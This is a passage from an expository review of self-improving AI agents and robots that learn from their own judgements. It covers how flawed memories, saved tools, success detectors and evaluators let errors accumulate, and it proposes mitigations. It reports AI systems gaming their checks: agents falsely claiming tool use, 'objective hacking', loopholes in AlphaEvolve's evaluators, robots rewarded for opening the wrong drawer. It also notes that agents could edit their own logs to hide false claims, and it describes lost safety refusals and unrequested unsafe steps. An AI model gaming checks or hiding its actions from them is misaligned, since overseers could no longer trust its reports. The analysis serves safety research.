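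Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a safe response had become unsafe and found that most of the records described how to carry out a task. Such a record, like instructions for lighting a stove, may be harmless where the agent learned it. In up to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the record had mainly helped the agent format its commands properly, and the agent had previously been safe only because it couldn't complete the task.

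These experiments don't entirely rule out selection as a cause of the fall in refusals. An engineer could test this by comparing a memory of the best-scoring attempts with a memory of attempts picked at random from the same tasks. If refusals fell equally with both, selecting by score would not be the cause.

### Saved tools and workflows

A tool is easier to reuse than a note, since the agent can run it without working through the problem again. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless, such as extracting an archive's files into a folder, and the agent could write a program for it and save that as a tool. The second task was similar but riskier. For example, the archive might contain a file path designed to reach the system's password file.

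On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases. In 34.5 per cent the saved tool itself was flawed, and in 31 per cent the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. The flawed tools are criterion-shaped errors, since they did what the first task required and nothing tested them on a hostile file. They resemble Campbell's fruit tree, which does well in the conditions that shaped it. In another example, an agent wrote a tool for removing names, phone numbers and other identifying details from customer data, then used it on medical data. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

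Liu and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, which reused tools unsafely in 24 to 56 per cent of cases. They report a rate of zero before the agents had saved any tools, but this rate counts only reuse of saved tools, so it had to be zero. A better comparison would have the agent write a new program for the second task. If that program had the same flaw just as often, saving the tool would have preserved the error without making it more common.

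Someone may also attack an agent by hiding malicious code in a tool that the agent downloads. The best model that Shao and colleagues tested refused only about 7 per cent of such tools.

Sometimes the error enters when the agent turns an attempt into a reusable skill. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes agents that carry out a task labelled "monitoring" or "setup" in an unsafe way. The agent saves the unsafe steps as a skill, with the label as the signal for when to use it. When a later, harmless task has the same label, the agent repeats those steps even though nobody asked for them. In Price equation terms, this is a transmission failure, because the saved skill leaves out the circumstances in which the agent learned it.

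Shao and colleagues found a similar drop in refusals when they let a program improve an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps the agent follows. After 20 rounds of improvement on ordinary coding problems, the agent's refusal rate on harmful requests had fallen from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions and had the model combine them or choose among them. This last step tended to favour the most detailed solution.

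That could do a lot of damage. If each attempt is a refusal 36.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three are refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time. An agent that always prefers a solution to a refusal would therefore refuse about as rarely as this one did. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match may be partly luck. But selection could well explain these lost refusals, unlike the ones lost after reading notes.

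### Memories that grow too large

In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied memory over a longer period by running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, through 450 programming tasks with two existing memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory saves routines, and ReasoningBank saves lessons from successes and failures. Neither removed old entries. Both helped at first, but the agent later did worse than the same model with no memory, both on the first 50 tasks and on 50 new ones.

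Song and colleagues suggest two causes. New entries may crowd out useful old ones, so the agent no longer retrieves them. The agent may also overrate its own flawed attempts, save bad advice, and keep rereading it. Only the bad advice comes from a flawed criterion for what to save, and the experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

Their own system, Hippo, attempts each task eight times with the same memory. A judge looks for attempts that failed or that succeeded for the wrong reasons. Hippo then compares the attempts, writes a lesson that includes when to apply it, checks the lesson against related entries, and deletes any it replaces. After 400 tasks, its memory held 83 entries, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank. Hippo solved 86 per cent of the early tasks and 82 per cent of the new ones, while the better of the other two systems solved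 62 and 60 per cent. A version of Hippo that never deleted anything scored 14 and 16 points lower, so deleting entries accounts for more than half of Hippo's lead.

Revision can also do harm. Song and colleagues compared several ways of keeping lessons on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites:

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
| A lesson from each attempt, never revised | 61.3% |
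| Lessons from comparing attempts, never revised | 70.1% |
| Lessons from comparing attempts, repeatedly rewritten | 54.6% |
| Lessons from comparing attempts, with outdated ones replaced (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Repeated rewriting did much worse than having no memory. We would expect this if each rewrite loses a little information. If an entry keeps 95 per cent of its useful detail each time, about 60 per cent is left after ten rewrites. Hippo avoids this gradual loss by leaving an entry's text unchanged until it deletes the whole entry.

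Even an official answer key can lead an agent to retain bad behavior that happens to meet the criterion. On some web tasks the correct answer is "N/A", and an agent that searched badly or crashed could give that answer and get credit for it. The memory then recorded giving up as a success, and the agent gave up again on later tasks. When Song and colleagues replaced their judge with simple right-or-wrong labels, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the website. The largest drop was on the map site, which had the most cases of this kind.

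Song and colleagues also argue that a memory system should beat retrying. On four of the websites, the model without memory succeeded on 64.3 per cent of single attempts, and it completed 73.6 per cent of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo averaged 71.8 per cent per attempt on the same sites. This is slightly below the eight-attempt figure, but retrying reaches that figure only if something can reliably pick out the successful attempt.

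### Repairing a memory

The easiest fix is to tell the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, this lowered the average rate of unsafe responses in the hand-written cases from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. It also raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. The safety prompt that Liu and colleagues used helped little in customer service, and two models became less safe in sales.

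Deleting records that led to bad results works only if the agent can recognise bad results. Xiong and colleagues removed records whose later uses had scored poorly. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when the scores came from known answers, but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent when they came from the lenient language model. Deletion is another round of selection, and a flawed criterion can do as much damage there as when the agent decides what to save. Deleting records that the agent rarely retrieved was safer. It cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,881 records to 379 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

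*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that if an agent chooses which memories to keep by how well tasks went, it may discard a safety rule that never earned a reward. Later versions of the agent would then have no record that the rule existed. An engineer could prevent this by storing such rules where the agent can't delete them.

Storing refusals and failures has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added an agent's refusals of harmful tasks to its memory, the agent behaved more safely but also refused or failed more harmless tasks. Imitation can explain both effects, since an agent that reads many refusals will refuse more often. Failures seem to be more useful when there is a success to compare them with. In Song and colleagues' WebArena experiments, lessons from groups of attempts that had mostly failed raised the success rate by 13 points on the tasks that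 received them, while lessons from groups with no successes raised it by only 3.3 points.

Xie and colleagues let agents correct their own memories before answering. In the advice cases without biased feedback, this reduced the share of unsafe answers in the third round from 75 to 35 per cent, while a safety prompt alone reduced it to 55 per cent. In the tool tasks, correcting memories reduced the share only from 84 to 76 per cent. A likely reason is that agents giving advice could also search the web, whereas those doing tool tasks had to find the errors using the same model that had been acting on them.

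Another approach tests an update before the agent stores it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes a system that tries to show that a proposed memory is harmful and saves it only if that attempt fails. The system reduced unsafe updates and damage to the agent's existing abilities, and it had the best memory performance of the methods compared. This is close to Popper's idea of a good test, because a proposed memory can fail it. However, testing every proposed memory requires extra computation, and a stricter test may reject useful lessons along with harmful ones.

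## Robots and other embodied agents

Campbell thought that eyesight and thinking spare an animal from making direct trials in the world. A robot makes a direct trial whenever it moves, since a cup that it fails to grip stays on the table whatever its model predicted. Robots might therefore keep fewer of their own mistakes than agents that only produce text, though something still has to compare the result with the instruction. When an animal makes a fatal mistake, its death does the selecting, because it can have no more offspring. A robot that drops an apple beside the bowl keeps working, and often a learned model classifies the attempt as a success or failure.

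### What the world rules out

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent of this kind for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program for it and runs the program in the game. Programs that attempt something impossible in the game fail. For example, one that tried to make an acacia axe stopped with an error because the game has no such item, and GPT-4 rewrote it to make a wooden axe. A second copy of GPT-4 then reads a description of the agent's situation and judges whether the task is complete. The agent saves the program in a library if it is, and moves on to another task if four rounds of rewriting fail.

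Over 160 rounds, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. Without the second GPT-4's check, it found 73 per cent fewer items. Another agent, AutoGPT, failed at all four tasks in a new game world, but completed three of them at least once when given Voyager's library of programs.

The game selected only against programs that could not run, so GPT-4, acting as a critic, had to reject those that ran but did the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues describe only one mistake by the critic, which was failing to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. That kind of mistake wastes attempts but doesn't add a faulty program to the library. They don't report how often the critic accepted a program that had failed, which we would need to know to make a forecast.

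A simulator can also score the robot's attempts. In *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the simulated environment returns a reward of 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't. This is close to direct selection, because the robot's beliefs don't affect the reward. However, a programmer wrote the rule for what counts as reaching the goal, and that rule can be wrong.

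### Judging an attempt from images

Outside a simulator, no such rule is available, so *EVOLVE-VLA* (Bai, Gao and Shou, 2025) scores attempts with a learned model. It trains a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot arm's movements. The tasks come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose hardest set, LIBERO-Long, requires several steps per task. The robot attempts a task several times, the scoring model estimates each attempt's progress, and training makes the attempts with higher estimates more likely. Training therefore stores the results in the weights, as in TTRL.

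The second model compares two images and estimates how far the later one has advanced the task, as a percentage c. Comparing the end of a long attempt with its beginning gave unreliable estimates, so the program saves an image every 64 steps and compares the current view with the latest saved one. It then updates the total progress, v:

new v = old v + (100 − old v) × c / 100

Two consecutive estimates of 50 per cent bring the total to 50 and then 75 per cent. Bai and colleagues also started with short attempts and lengthened them as training went on. Average success over the four sets of tasks rose from 89.2 to 95.8 per cent. For a robot that had seen only one demonstration of each task, success rose from 43.6 to 61.3 per cent.

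These gains are surprising because the estimator was bad at detecting whether a task was finished. On 100 successes and 100 failures, it had an F-score of 0.20. An F-score combines the share of successes detected with the share of detections that are correct, and labelling every attempt a success would have scored 0.67. If this is the standard F-score, the estimator detected between 11 and 22 of the 100 successes. Training could still work because better attempts needed only to score higher on average than worse ones. When Bai and colleagues converted the estimates to yes-or-no labels, success on LIBERO-Long rose only from 85.8 to 87.7 per cent. With graded scores, it reached 91.3 per cent, and gradually lengthening the attempts raised it to 94.4 per cent.

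Some attempts brought the objects very close to the goal and earned high progress scores, although the simulator marked the task unfinished. This is a criterion-shaped error if the simulator's result was correct, but its results were sometimes wrong. In one case it marked a book as shelved because the book's coordinates were within the limits, even though the book wasn't properly inside the shelf. Bai and colleagues don't count how often either kind of mismatch occurred.

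A robot trained on LIBERO-Long also improved on a set of tasks it had never practised, with its success rate rising from 0 to 20.8 per cent. This need not contradict the prediction that selection cannot amplify an absent trait, although it seems to. With 50 trials on each of ten tasks, a robot with a true success rate of up to about 0.6 per cent could have had no successes. The progress scores also rewarded parts of a task, such as reaching for the right object, so training could have built up a success from steps the robot already took fairly often.

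### Ranking actions before the robot tries them

A robot can also score possible movements in advance and carry out only the best one. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) added this kind of selection to OpenVLA, a VLA model. The system samples a few movements from OpenVLA and decides by majority vote whether the gripper should be open or closed. It then generates 16 similar movements, and a learned verifier picks one. This takes about 650 milliseconds, and the system saves nothing afterwards.

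The verifier learned from 20 million comparisons between pairs of movements. In each pair, the movement closer to what an expert had done at the same moment counted as better, whether or not it would have worked. A good but unusual movement could therefore get a low rating. On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, the robot still succeeded in 60 per cent of 40 trials with the verifier, compared with 35 per cent for OpenVLA alone. It succeeded in 30 per cent with V-GPS, an older system whose value function learned to predict which actions lead to good outcomes. On LIBERO-Long, the verifier raised success from 49.8 to 56.5 per cent.

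Kwok and colleagues also tested a perfect verifier, which always chose the movement closest to the expert's. When it chose from more than 100 completely random movements, the error was smaller than that of OpenVLA's first choice. For a single movement, then, a good enough selection criterion can make up for completely unguided guesses.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the verifier is wrong, using a verifier whose errors the researchers could control. The verifier simulated each candidate movement five steps ahead and scored it for progress and safety. In some runs, the researchers gave it object positions that were typically about 10 centimetres off in each direction, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The table shows averages over 60 simulated tasks, and the middle column also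 averages over these three kinds of error.

| | One candidate | 75 candidates, flawed verifier | 75 candidates, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Selection by a flawed verifier helped a little on average but made results worse on some tasks. The robot succeeded in handing over a can of soda in five of ten attempts with 5 candidates, but in only one of ten with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed the effect strongly, so it isn't typical. The robot almost never succeeded in placing a frying pan when the verifier used the wrong object positions, but always did with a perfect verifier and enough candidates. The samples must therefore have included good movements that the flawed verifier failed to select.

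When the object positions were wrong, the number of decisions that selected an unsafe movement the verifier had predicted to be safe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A rule against choosing movements predicted to be unsafe can't prevent these errors, because the verifier misclassifies the movements as safe. Choosing at random among candidates, with a preference for high scores, worked somewhat better than always taking the highest-scoring one. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, this method raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent.

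Best-of-n normally carries nothing from one round to the next, but here each round starts with the arm and the objects where the previous movement left them. The robot chooses a new movement every five steps, or up to 40 times per attempt. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe without the verifier detecting it, about 55 per cent of full-length attempts would include at least one such choice. Resetting the scene removes the effects of earlier movements, unless something has broken.

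Some newer methods use a value function for learning too. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026), simulated walking robots adjust their policy weights on slippery ground or under a heavy load, using a value function from earlier training in place of a reward. The method corrects for the value function's overconfident predictions in conditions absent from its training, and it improved performance by up to 80 per cent.

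Learning from completed attempts could correct a verifier, but how well this works depends on which attempts the robot makes. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) found that recordings of random actions improved a verifier more than recordings from a robot that was already using a verifier. Such a robot mostly takes the actions its verifier scores highly. If the verifier wrongly gives a good movement a low score, the robot rarely tries it, so the mistake is hard to discover.

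### How many accepted attempts are failures

A success detector judges from images whether a finished attempt succeeded, and a robot may save or learn from the attempts it accepts. The share of these that are actually failures depends on the detector and on how often the robot succeeds. If the detector accepts 90 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures, and the robot succeeds 30 per cent of the time, 100 attempts produce on average 27 accepted successes and 7 accepted failures, so about 21 per cent of the accepted attempts are failures. If the robot succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, the same detector accepts 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures on average, and the share of failures rises to about 68 per cent.

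Real detectors are often worse than this. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best detector averaged 77 per cent, and none exceeded 60 per cent on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two small parts are touching. The table assumes that each detector is equally accurate on successes and failures.

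| Successes accepted | Failures accepted | False share if the robot succeeds 30% of the time | False share if it succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 21% | 68% |
| 77% | 23% | 41% | 85% |
| 60% | 40% | 61% | 93% |

The true shares could be higher, because Navasardyan and colleagues noticed that a detector tended to assume success when the images were unclear. In one recording the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the detector's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. They studied the reasoning of only one detector, though. On 30 staged kitchen failures, the detector with the best overall average accepted 18 as successes, and RoboReward-8B, which was designed to supply rewards, accepted all 30. Other detectors tend to report failure instead. RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30, but it rejects almost everything. It scored about 81 per cent on its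 makers' own test largely because about 80 per cent of the attempts there were failures.

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) measured the false share directly in simulation. It examined 500 attempts flagged as successes for each of two tasks, and found that 47.6 per cent of the attempts to transfer an object and 31.8 per cent of the attempts to insert one had failed. These shares would change with the difficulty of the tasks, but they are within the range that the table suggests.

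Detectors can be very accurate on attempts like those they were trained on. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent on new attempts by the same model of robot. On attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the detector scored a random success above a random failure 89 per cent of the time. The figure for the general model it was built from was 90 per cent, so the extra training did not help there.

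*FailBench* found the same pattern for Guardian, a detector that did better than its base model on the two sources related to its training and worse on the other eleven. *Guardian* (2025) reports that the detector raised a robot's success rate from 45 to 54 per cent in simulation. In separate trials on a real robot, using the base model as the detector made the robot perform worse in normal conditions. If the robots' tasks resembled Guardian's training examples, as Campbell's account of stand-ins would suggest, these gains are compatible with its poor results on unrelated sources.

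### Which false successes multiply

The detector has improved the mixture: 95 per cent of the original attempts were failures, but only 68 per cent of the records in the store are false. Suppose the robot's next attempts copy the accepted ones exactly. Each round then multiplies the odds of success by nine, because the detector accepts successes nine times as often as failures. Errors do not accumulate in this case, and the success rate rises from 5 to 32 per cent, then to 81 and 97 per cent.

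This calculation assumes that the detector is equally likely to accept every kind of failure. Suppose instead that the robot is told to open a drawer and opens the wrong one in 5 per cent of attempts. The detector accepts 95 per cent of these and only about 5 per cent of other failures, so it still accepts 10 per cent of failures overall.

| Rounds | Success, all failures equally likely to pass | Success, wrong drawer usually passes | Wrong drawer |
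|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 34% |
| 2 | 81% | 46% | 51% |
| 3 | 97% | 46% | 54% |
| 10 | over 99% | 37% | 63% |

Only the second case leads to a lasting error, but an ordinary test of the detector on the robot's first attempts would give the same result in both.

*CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot policy trained against Robometer, a learned model that scores attempts from images. As training went on, the robot opened the correct drawer more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. When the reward came from the simulator's own success check instead, only the successes increased. Most other failures scored very low with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer scored well above the average attempt, and training reinforced it even though it did not score above opening the right one.

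*CriticHack* predicted which settings would have this effect, in some cases before any training. It used a formula for training that penalises departures from the original behaviour. The new probability of an attempt is proportional to

old probability × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β allows larger departures. Suppose 20 per cent of attempts succeed and score 0.9, 10 per cent open the wrong drawer and score 0.8, and the rest score 0.2. With β = 0.2, successes rise to 71 per cent and wrong drawers to 22 per cent. With β = 0.05, the successes outcompete the wrong drawers, which fall to 6 per cent. Robometer's overall error rate would not be enough for a forecast like this.

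### The hardest tasks

The base-rate example suggests that errors shaped by the selection criterion should build up first on the tasks a robot finds hardest. An experiment in *Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which trained robots without any outside score, seems to confirm this. For each task, the program rewards attempts for moving similarly to the one in which the policy was most confident. It also keeps the five most confident attempts from earlier rounds as examples. The method resembles TTRL but uses confidence instead of a majority vote.

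With one demonstration per task, the success rate rose by 20 to 24 percentage points on the three easier sets of LIBERO tasks, from starting rates between 55 and 64 per cent. On LIBERO-Long, it fell from 17.3 to 11.0 per cent. With the progress estimator in *EVOLVE-VLA*, the success rate on LIBERO-Long rose from a similar starting point.

| Demonstrations per task | Source of the reward | LIBERO-Long before | LIBERO-Long after |
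|---|---|---|---|
| All available | The policy's own confidence | 86.5% | 95.3% |
| All available | A separate progress estimator | 85.8% | 94.4% |
| One | The policy's own confidence | 17.3% | 11.0% |
| One | A separate progress estimator | 15.1% | 37.1% |

Difficulty alone therefore doesn't determine whether training does harm. The results on the four sets fit the forecast about starting shares better, since confidence tends to favour whatever the policy already does. But that forecast doesn't fully explain another simulation, in which Chen and colleagues used the same method on a two-armed robot that lifted a pot in only 10.1 per cent of attempts, and its success rate rose to 39.8 per cent. Lifting the pot is a short task, and the failures may have been too varied for confidence to favour any one of them. A rare success can still be the attempt the policy is most confident about, just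 as a right answer with a small share can win a vote if the wrong answers are scattered.

It is also unclear whether the loss on LIBERO-Long arose because the selection criterion favoured a particular mistake. Chen and colleagues think the reward became mostly noise there, so the policy drifted at random. If so, repeated runs should fail in different ways. If the criterion did favour one mistake, the failed attempts should become more alike, which could be visible in the recordings.

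### The cost of physical trials

A language model can produce 64 answers in the time a robot takes to make one attempt, and the objects the robot moves have to be put back before the next attempt. At one minute per attempt, including the reset, a robot that makes eight attempts at each of ten tasks per update needs more than five days of continuous work for 100 updates. Bai and colleagues name training time as an obstacle to using their method on real robots. They also warn that a robot exploring freely early in training could damage itself or its surroundings.

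Physical robots therefore go through few rounds of selection, with few attempts in each. This slows the spread of errors, but it also slows the loss of bad habits and makes luck more important. If a habit gains 5 per cent on its rivals per round, the gain would hardly be noticeable after three rounds.

A robot can save time by practising in a world model, which generates the images that the robot's movements would produce. Chen and colleagues tried this on LIBERO's spatial tasks and raised the success rate from 61.2 to 63.3 per cent. Practice in the ordinary simulator had raised it from 63.6 to 84.0 per cent on the same tasks, though the two experiments may have differed in other ways. A world model is another substitute for the real world, and the robot could learn to exploit the model's errors too.

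None of these studies followed a physical robot that kept learning from its own scores over weeks or months of use. The trials on real robots were short and the longer training took place in simulators, so they don't show how quickly false successes would build up in a home or a factory. To find out, an engineer would need to keep recordings of both rejected and accepted attempts and have people regularly check a random sample of each.

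## Checks from outside the agent: code, proofs and independent graders

A short program that tests every number from 1 to 1,000 will find 199 multiples of 6 or 15, even if the agent running it would have voted for 221. Such a program is an external check, a test whose result does not depend on the agent's beliefs. If Campbell's theory is right, an agent with a good external check should accumulate knowledge instead of errors, because a mistake no longer scores well just because it is common.

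### How program search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that improves programs over many rounds:

1. A user supplies a basic working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other earlier programs and their scores.
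3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, often on easy tests first so that poor candidates fail cheaply.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, which favours high scorers but also preserves variety, and the next round begins.

The best-known result is for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each candidate to the nearest whole or half number so that a method that was only approximately right could not pass. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the model the same starting program in every round, it did worse on both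 tasks they tried, so the database contributed to the results.

Google also uses AlphaEvolve's programs in its data centres, where engineers limited the harm a bad program could do. For each incoming job, one program ranks the machines that the scheduler has already found able to run it. The engineers scored candidates in a simulator of past workloads, tested the winner on recent, unseen workloads, and measured it again after installing it everywhere. On average, it recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, according to Tamulevičius, a Google engineer. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

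Writing the evaluator can take a few hours or many months. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and usually needed at most a few hours to set one up. On a simple problem, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Running the evaluator can also be slow, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that need experiments done by hand.

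### Keeping solutions and updating weights

AlphaEvolve does not change the language model's weights during a search. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train the model as well. Their method, TTT-Discover, works on a single problem for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step. Each attempt starts from a solution in the store, and the program prefers starting points that scored well, led to high scores, or have had few tries. Training then reinforces each attempt according to a weight:

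w = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR)

Here R is the attempt's score and β sets how strongly training favours the best attempts. As in the Price equation, the average weight is 1. Suppose 63 of 64 attempts score 1 and the other scores 1.5. With β = 2, the best attempt gets a weight of 2.6 and the rest get 0.97. With β = 10, the best gets 45 and the rest get 0.30, so one attempt has most of the total weight. The program adjusts β to keep updates from becoming too large.

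This would be dangerous with a learned scorer, because a few badly overrated answers can dominate its highest scores. It is much safer when the evaluator can calculate the score exactly. One of the test problems, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. Anyone can recompute the limit that a proposed split achieves. The table compares TTT-Discover with the best human results and with best-of-n using the same model and number of attempts.

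| | Erdős problem (lower is better) | Running time of a graphics-chip program, in microseconds | Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1,371 | 0.64 |
| Best of 25,600 attempts | 0.380906 | 5,390 | 0.62 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1,161 | 0.71 |

AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924 on the Erdős problem. Best-of-n beat that too, so some of the improvement may come from using a different model. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve's result is still better.

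Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested how much of the speed of the graphics-chip program came from the stored solutions and how much from the updated weights. These are the times in microseconds from the researchers' own timer, which differs slightly from the official one:

| | Attempts start from scratch | Attempts start from stored solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights updated | 5,274 | 1,203 |

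Storing solutions cut the time by more than half. Updating the weights made almost no difference on its own, but it helped a lot once the agent could also build on earlier solutions. This fits Cziko's distinction between single-step and cumulative selection. A very fast program needs many improvements, and a model starting from scratch has to make them all in one attempt.

An accurate score doesn't guarantee that longer training helps. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) rewarded a model for code that ran well, and the model peaked after one or two updates and then got worse. The paper suggests that longer training helped less here than in TTT-Discover because attempts earned useful rewards more often, which left little to gain from long exploration. TTT-Discover also returns the best solution from any step, so it keeps a good solution even if the model later gets worse.

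### Requirements that the evaluator misses

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in its evaluators instead of solving the problem. One cause was that the evaluator checked a condition only at certain points, although it had to hold everywhere.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at each of these points, so it passes, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. Checking every hundredth would catch this function, but cos(200πx) would still pass. A search that runs for thousands of rounds has many chances to find such a function if violating the condition improves the score.

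The solutions to the Erdős problem avoid this gap because they are step functions, which stay constant over short intervals. The quantity the evaluator needs to maximise is therefore linear between grid points, so its maximum must be at one of them. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the result, confirmed that checking a finite set of points is enough.

Where no such shortcut exists, people may have to do the final check. AlphaEvolve made one component of a language model 32 per cent faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. These tests could miss a rare failure. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

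The evaluator may also check a requirement correctly but omit something users need. TTT-Discover's graphics-chip program saves time by storing some numbers at lower precision. The organisers of the competition that supplied the task said this was within the rules, but warned that it could make calculations unstable in full-scale use. An agent that selects for speed will tend to give up as much precision as the rules allow.

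The results on cell data show why testing on new data isn't always enough. The task is to remove noise from measurements of which genes each cell is using. TTT-Discover searched with one dataset and then improved the score on two others, so it hadn't simply fitted the first. But the same measures of success were used for all three. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the method, cautioned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues give a similar warning.

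### When the agent can change the evidence

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody could build a practical version before powerful language-model agents appeared, and that the Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. This system edits its own code, tries the new version on tasks, and adds it to an archive from which later versions can descend.

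*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it had not used. An automatic check scored the agent's logs, giving up to one point for avoiding such false claims. If there were none, the agent could earn another point for using tools throughout. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the problem. Another scored highly without fixing it, which the researchers call "objective hacking".

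The check was independent of the agent's beliefs, but it relied on logs that the agent's own code produced. The version that scored 1.67 descended from one that had improved the logging so that false claims were easier to detect. An agent that can change its logging could also use that ability to hide false claims from the check. It would be safer to have a separate program, which the agent cannot edit, record each tool use.

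The researchers hid the checking code from the agent while it was rewriting itself. Cheating was more common when the agent could see the code. We would expect this from Kronfeldner's idea of coupling, because an agent that can read the criterion can aim its guesses at it. Hiding the code makes the guesses blinder to the criterion, but an agent may still find a loophole by chance.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which also evaluates an agent by how well its descendants do. This could help identify an agent that scores poorly but makes good changes to itself. But it wouldn't remove a cheat that descendants inherit, because they would score highly too.

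### Proof checkers

Proof checkers are the strictest external checks. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so it doesn't matter how the agent came up with the proof. Stroebl and colleagues found that when programs are checked by ordinary tests, more attempts can lead to more wrong programs passing. An agent using a proof checker can make a million attempts without increasing the risk of accepting an invalid proof.

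Georgiev and colleagues used Lean on a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They looked for small ones in a grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and a line that leaves one side comes back on the other. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. A second system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and the researchers compared it with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, then turned one such proof into a form that Lean could check.

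This last step worked only for fairly simple proofs whose ingredients were already in Lean's mathematical library. In four dimensions, the proof used more advanced mathematics, which AlphaProof couldn't handle. Deep Think gave only an approximate formula for this case, and the researchers couldn't compare it directly with the sizes they had computed, so they checked the proof by hand.

Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, "range 1000" means the numbers from 0 to 999. If an agent uses it to state the question about multiples of 6 or 15, the count includes 0, and the agent can prove that the answer is 200. The proof is valid, but the original question started at 1.

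The danger is greater if the agent writes its own formal statements and keeps whichever ones it can prove. Suppose it states a hard problem correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the other 5 per cent of its statements are accidentally much easier. If it can prove 1 per cent of the correct statements and half of the easy ones, about 72 per cent of its finished proofs will prove the wrong statement. These would be criterion-shaped errors, even though Lean checked every proof correctly. To prevent them, a person could check and fix the statement before the search begins, and test it on small cases with known answers.

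### Executed code in a majority vote

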